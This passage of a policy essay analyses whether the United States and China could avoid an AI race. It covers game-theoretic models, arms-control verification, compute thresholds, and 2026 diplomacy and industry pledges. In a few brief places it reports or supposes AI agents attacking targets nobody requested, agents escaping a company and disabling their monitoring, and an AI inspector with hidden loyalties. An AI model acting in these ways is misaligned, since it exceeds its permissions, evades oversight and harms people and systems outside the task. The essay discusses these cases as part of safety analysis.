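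The 2025 model helps to explain why accumulating risk could matter so much. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each state 100, and each year of racing adds a 3% chance of one. Over a five-year race the expected harm is about 14, which is less than the G of 16 in the example, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Over ten years the expected harm is about 26, which is more than G, so the game becomes a trust dilemma. Governments would therefore have more reason to avoid a race if they expected it to be long.

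Cooperation is also easier if the race has no finishing line. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two companies that can change speed at any time and keep earning profits unless a disaster ends them. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible whenever the most capable AI gets ahead of it. The companies always race if the risk is low and keep pace with safety research if it is high. At risk levels in between, either outcome is stable. For example, if racing would make profits grow five percentage points a year faster, two equally advanced companies would both be better off keeping pace once racing carried more than about a 5% yearly chance of disaster. Faster safety research makes restraint easier, because companies give up less speed by waiting for it. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States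 and China. They would apply only if ASI did not give its first owner a decisive advantage, because a state that expected to disarm its rival would not worry about the rival's later response.

### When the rival is already racing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* presents the main challenge to the trust dilemma, arguing that a shared disaster cannot deter states once a race has begun. Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe, and that a disaster would do 100 in damage to each state. Deployment is then worth the risk only if the prize is worth at least 37.5 ((10 + 0.2 × 100)/0.8). But the risk of disaster is the same whichever state goes first, so if the winner takes everything, going first is better than coming second once the prize is worth more than 12.5 (10/0.8). If the prize is worth between 12.5 and 37.5, both states rush to deploy,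 even though each expects deployment to leave it worse off than if neither deployed. The paper calls this range the "suicide region". A worse disaster makes the region larger. If the damage would be 1,000, the upper limit rises to 262.5 while the lower limit stays at 12.5.

The RAND model gives a similar result. If China races, the United States gains 16 by racing too, whether the shared harm is 10 or 25. The preemption paper is therefore compatible with a trust dilemma, in which racing is always the best response to a rival that races. Its conclusion is pessimistic because it assumes that the rival is already accelerating, which describes American AI companies better than the Chinese state.

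The paper also suggests guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize. In the same example, if that share were 40%, a state would go first only for a prize of at least 62.5. That is also the smallest prize that would make the risk worthwhile, so the suicide region disappears. But a state with a decisive military advantage could refuse to share.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defends the prisoner's dilemma in another way, by assuming that states care more about being ahead than about being safe. It measures a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". By this measure, a state that pauses alone always loses security. But the formula has no term for a disaster that harms both states, so it cannot rule out that fear of such a disaster would restrain them. It fits governments that see loss of control as a distant problem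 and defeat as an immediate one, and some governments may well think this way.

### Unequal rivals

All these calculations treat the two states as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leader and a follower, each of which either pauses or races. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. The table applies the paper's formulas to a contest in which the loser gets nothing and luck plays a moderate part (σ = 0.2 in its notation). In the last column, the leader would win 80% of the time if both sides made the same choice.

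| Harm from catastrophe (value of winning = 1) | Equal rivals | Leader with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 1 | Trust dilemma | Leader pauses, follower races |
| 2 | Trust dilemma | Both pause |
| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

When the harm is 1, equal rivals could agree to pause, but if the rivals are unequal, the follower would race even if it knew that the leader would not. Racing raises the follower's chance of winning from 20% to about 35%. The leader still prefers to pause, because it will probably win and does not want to risk a catastrophe. When the harm is 2, inequality instead helps the rivals pause. The leader pauses whatever the follower does, and the follower then has more to fear from a catastrophe than it could gain by racing.

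The United States was ahead in 2026, so the model suggests that China would be harder to persuade to pause. But a pause in this model is a slower, safer race that one side still eventually wins, so the leader gives up very little by agreeing to it. Under a ban that left nobody with ASI, the leader would give up a likely victory and might be the one to refuse.

### Different beliefs about the danger

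Abraham and colleagues assume that both governments have the same view of the risks and gains. If the governments disagree, one that is sceptical of the risks can be enough to prevent cooperation. Suppose that in the RAND example the United States puts the harm from racing at 25 and China puts it at 10. China will race whatever the United States does. The United States would prefer both to be careful, but if it knows what China believes, it will race too.

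Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about loss of control, which would make a pause easier to agree on. They point to the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and to the network of AI safety institutes that followed. Most of this evidence predates Trump's second term, and his administration has shown less concern. The *Qiushi* article of 2026 is a more recent sign that people close to the Chinese leadership take the danger seriously.

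Greater fear of a disaster can give a state more reason to race. According to the preemption paper, a state that considers itself more careful than its rival has an extra incentive to go first, which the paper calls the "saviour premium". Suppose the United States thinks its own AGI would be safe with 80% probability and China's with only 70%. The lower risk from deploying first is worth 10 to the United States if a disaster would mean a loss of 100, and 100 if the loss would be 1,000. If China believes the reverse, both would race in the name of safety. The paper finds similar reasoning in the statements of several AI company leaders. Agreeing that ASI is dangerous is therefore not enough to prevent a race if each side thinks the other would handle it worse.

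### More players, and companies

Most of these models have only two players, because few countries have the chips and researchers to compete. The unilateralist's curse suggests that more players would make restraint harder, because any one of them could start a race.

Abraham and colleagues also assume that governments decide how fast their countries develop AI. In the United States, companies have mostly made that decision. Two governments could be in a trust dilemma while their companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, for example because a company would gain customers by racing but bear only a small part of the harm. An agreement between the governments would then work only if each could restrain its own companies. A government can at least fine companies that break its laws, which nobody can easily do to a great power. Roussel and colleagues add that politicians have incentives of their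 own. A president who faces an election within four years may choose a quick success over a policy that would be better for the country in the long run.

After Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support, according to Fudenberg and Koh. In a trust dilemma, such statements could help each company believe that the others would slow down too. But a company in a prisoner's dilemma would have just as much reason to make them, because it would also want its competitors to slow down. The statements alone therefore cannot show which game the companies are playing.

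The fact that companies are racing also does not show that they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Companies in a trust dilemma would race too if they expected one another to, and so would companies that had misjudged their own interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly in a competitor's own interest. Better evidence would come from how competitors responded if they saw a company slow down. Slowing down too would suggest a trust dilemma, while speeding up to take its customers would suggest a prisoner's dilemma.

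## Whether an agreement not to race could be verified and kept

In a trust dilemma, a government keeps an agreement only while it is confident enough that its rival is doing the same. Verification can provide that confidence by making cheating visible.

### Why states rarely limit their weapons

Arms control agreements are uncommon, even though two rivals that made equal cuts to their weapons could save money and be as safe as before. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which Katzke and Futerman summarise, that a state will sign only if it can see enough to be sure the other side is not cheating. But inspectors who see that much may also learn things that would help their own state win a war. If no level of inspection is both thorough enough and safe enough, the rivals keep arming even though both would prefer to stop.

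Suppose each inspection has a 20% chance of finding a secret project, and both sides want at least an 80% chance of finding one in any year. They would need eight inspections a year, which give about an 83% chance (1 − 0.8⁸). If each inspection also has a 5% chance of exposing a vital military secret, eight inspections have a 34% chance of exposing at least one, and a government might well refuse them. At 1% per inspection, the yearly risk would be about 8%, which a government might accept.

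Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) argues that this trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others, depending on how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use and how deeply the technology is built into the economy and the armed forces.

| | Confined to a few sites | Used throughout the economy and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | A brief inspection is enough and exposes little | Inspectors can count from a distance, as with warships |
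| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Inspectors must look closely but learn little else, as at nuclear plants | Inspectors must look closely and learn a great deal, as with cyber weapons |

States accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because an inspector in a nuclear power station learns almost nothing about the country's tanks or aircraft.

### Whether superintelligence passes these tests

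Katzke and Futerman agree that an agreement covering AI in general would probably fail, because businesses and armies use much the same systems. They think ASI is different. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, full of recognisable AI chips, so it would stand out from most civilian work. ASI does not exist yet, so no economy depends on it. A state could also keep the chips that run its military AI away from its largest training sites, so that inspectors could visit without seeing military systems.

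Vaynman and Volpe reach the opposite conclusion in *Competition and Collusion*, their chapter in the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, the bottom right of the table. They reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, because checking a general-purpose model would probably mean seeing its algorithms, training data and how a state uses it.

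The two pairs disagree partly because they imagine inspectors doing different jobs. Vaynman and Volpe assume that inspectors would have to examine the models themselves. Katzke and Futerman want to stop a certain kind of project from starting, which inspectors might check by counting buildings and chips. Counting them works only if ASI takes an unusually large amount of computing power and training it looks different from training the next commercial model.

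It is doubtful that training for artificial superintelligence (ASI) can be told apart from commercial training. Developers already use their commercial models to automate AI research, so a company's next product and its next step towards ASI could come from the same training run. The data centres that could produce ASI are already part of the economy, even though ASI itself is not. A workable agreement would therefore have to limit all the largest training projects, whatever their owners said they were for. Inspectors could check such a rule more easily than one that depended on a project's purpose, but companies would lose products they want to sell.

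Vaynman and Volpe also make the opposite assumption to Katzke and Futerman about the military value of ASI. Vaynman and Volpe expect the leading powers to reach each milestone at about the same time. They acknowledge in a footnote that if being first let a state eliminate its adversaries, the temptation to cheat could be too strong for any agreement to hold. Katzke and Futerman assume that ASI would give a state that power. They see this as a reason for an agreement, because a race for such a weapon would endanger the winner too.

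Which of them is right depends on what a government expects to happen if it cheats. If it expects a war or a loss of control, it has little reason to cheat, and imperfect checks are good enough. The agreement is in most danger from a government that believes ASI would give it a decisive military advantage and that it could keep ASI under control, which is the position Aschenbrenner wants the United States to be in. Such a government has a strong reason to cheat, so Vaynman and Volpe's warning applies.

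### A cartel for military AI

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognise instead of limiting AI. A small group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would agree on features that every military system must have. These might include a hidden digital mark, special chips, or networks with no connection to civilian ones. Members would audit one another and supply military AI only to countries that followed the same rules. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of nuclear exporters, works similarly. Its members kept sensitive technology from India until 2008, when India won an exemption.

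Governments have made similar technologies easier to tell apart before, sometimes without meaning to. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in underground silos to protect them from attack, while the space rockets stayed above ground, so an observer could distinguish the two.

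Companies might join for commercial reasons. American chemical manufacturers took part in the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI companies to be just as unwilling to lose military customers.

But the cartel would do little to stop a race to ASI. A cheating state would leave the mark off its system, and inspectors would still have to find it. A company could also develop ASI as a civilian product without breaking the rules. The proposal is better suited to future limits on particular weapons, such as autonomous drones. Katzke and Futerman would also leave drones, cyber weapons and biological weapons to separate agreements.

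### Ways of checking

| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and electricity use | New data centres and the power they draw | What the chips are computing |
| Counting chips | How much computing power a country has bought | Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad |
| Inspectors | What the chips at a site are doing | Sites that the state has not declared |
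| Whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Projects whose staff are loyal or afraid |

Satellite observation largely avoids Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting military secrets. Rivals can already photograph each other's data centres without permission, so using satellites to verify an agreement would give them little new information about those secrets.

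Counting chips is practical because few factories make the best ones. In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (2026), Chris Hyams, a former chief executive of the jobs website Indeed, cites an estimate that Chinese companies own only 5% of the world's AI computing power. But a developer can use chips it doesn't own. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that Chinese AI companies were getting around American chip controls by flying suitcases of hard drives abroad.

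Inspections can reveal more than satellite images, but they also expose more secrets. Devices built into the chips could do some of the inspectors' work, for example by recording how a data centre uses the chips. Relying on whistleblowers costs almost nothing, but American employees can speak out more safely than Chinese ones, so this method might give the United States less reassurance than it gives China.

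Katzke and Futerman recommend combining several methods, so that if one missed a secret project, another would probably catch it. If satellites, chip counts, inspectors and whistleblowers each had an independent 40% chance of catching a project, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. But satellites and chip counts could both miss a project that needed few chips. The chance of catching it with only inspectors and whistleblowers would be 64%.

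Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements. An AI inspector might, for example, examine a rival's records and report only whether the rival had broken the rules, which would protect the rival's other secrets. But both governments would have to be sure that the inspector was not secretly loyal to the other side, and hidden loyalties are hard to detect.

### When the same capability needs fewer chips

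Katzke and Futerman concede in a footnote that control would become harder if developers could spread the training of ASI across many sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power it needed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) has since estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient every year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 17,000 in one year, 2,800 in two years and fewer than 500 in three.

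In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that better algorithms had contributed more than anything else to the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's SB 53 uses that number to define a frontier model, so a treaty with the same threshold would not have covered most of those models. Kaplan added that public estimates of the computing power used for Claude models had usually been too high. A government that judged a rival's progress from its chips could make similar mistakes.

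Chips still matter because the first ASI might need as much computing power as anyone could assemble. The sixfold figure applies only to how quickly an existing level of capability becomes cheaper. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a limit on chips would also slow the search for better algorithms.

But a fixed limit would gradually stop working. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, governments would have to cut the limit sixfold a year to hold capability at the same level, and it would eventually cover ordinary businesses. They could test models directly instead, but testers would need access to the models, and Vaynman and Volpe expect states to refuse that kind of access. Katzke and Futerman's claim that a large project could not hide is still plausible, but their assumption that a dangerous project must be large was easier to defend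 in December 2024 than two years later. Counting chips could support an agreement for a few years, but probably not permanently.

### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026 and agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except for the name of the talks. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's name for AI, while the Chinese government calls them the "AI Dialogue".

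The Trump-Xi summit led to a dialogue on AI, but neither the United States nor China accepted any limit on its AI. Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would leave regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (Mills, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, 2026). China's government later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026).

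The plans were a little more specific by November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected another meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen that month to advance the dialogue. But on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

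Four days after the Washington summit, Trump and six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The audits could give the American government practice in checking what developers do, but China is not part of the accord and has no right to see the results.

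| Measure | Who takes part | Whether it binds anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and warning channel | United States and China | No binding limits on AI |
| White House accord | Six American companies | No, the commitments are voluntary |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Only by the company's own promise |
| California's SB 53 | Large AI developers | Yes, by law, but it covers safety plans and reports, not speed |

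As of early December 2026, the only measure that includes the Chinese government is therefore an agreement to talk and to exchange warnings.

### Amodei's plan to slow down

The embedded evaluators come from a plan that Anthropic's chief executive published in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers should slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He gives two reasons. AI has begun to speed up its own development, and in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a group of agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with similar faults could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps:

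1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading developer gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the developer keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

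Anthropic has committed only to the first step. Amodei acknowledges that parts of the second step are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is one likely obstacle, since it generally bars rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Dave Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he accepts Amodei's warning about a commercial race to the bottom but points out that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing could still tell the public about a broken promise if its contract allowed it.

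Other critics focus on China. According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard objects that Amodei never explains which capabilities make up the lead or how it would become military power. He also shares Katzke and Futerman's fear that a huge American lead could provoke a Chinese attack. Leavy (2026) makes the opposite complaint in the headline *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

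Hyams thinks slowing down would give China very little. He argues that Chinese companies rely heavily on distilling American models, so they would probably slow down too. How much they slowed would make a large difference to Amodei's plan. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and its companies slow to half speed. If China continues at full speed, it catches up after 12 months, and the slowdown has gained six months for safety work. If half of China's progress came from copying American models, China would slow to three-quarters of full speed. It would then need 24 months to catch up, and the slowdown would gain a year.

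Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. With a six-month lead, American companies could gain that much time only if China depended heavily on their models or also agreed to slow down. The third step, which he presents as perhaps the hardest, is therefore close to essential.

### Steps that need less trust

Governments can cooperate without verification when each would benefit from the other's action, even if it got nothing else in return. The best-known Cold War example is permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The United States began fitting them in the early 1960s, and American officials described them publicly in 1962, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would install similar locks. The Soviet Union later used coded locks too, though it is hard to tell how much the American example influenced it.

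The United States had good reason to want its enemy to have such locks, because a Soviet officer who launched a missile without orders could have destroyed an American city. Sharing the idea carried little risk, since a lock makes a weapon safer without making it more powerful.

Some AI safety research can also protect a rival country. A method for detecting that an agent has disabled its monitoring would protect Americans if Chinese developers used it, and Chinese people if American developers did. Rendall and colleagues want the United States to pursue cooperative safety work alongside its own. But a technique that makes an agent follow instructions more reliably might also make it a better hacker or military planner. Governments could begin with research that adds little to capability, such as tests for deception and descriptions of past failures, and keep their models and code private.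 Even then, a partial improvement in safety could tempt a state to deploy a system it would otherwise have held back.

The warning channel that Trump and Xi agreed to is another step of this kind. Agents that escape from an American company could attack computers in China, and Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the American government. A quick warning could prevent that mistake without any inspection of American laboratories. Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe it, since a government that had launched a cyberattack could also blame it on a runaway agent. They would have more reason to believe warnings if earlier ones had been accurate, so it would help to use the channel for minor incidents too.

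The channel also depends on companies promptly reporting incidents to their own governments. A delay as long as the one after Australia's Medicare breach would make a warning to Beijing useless.
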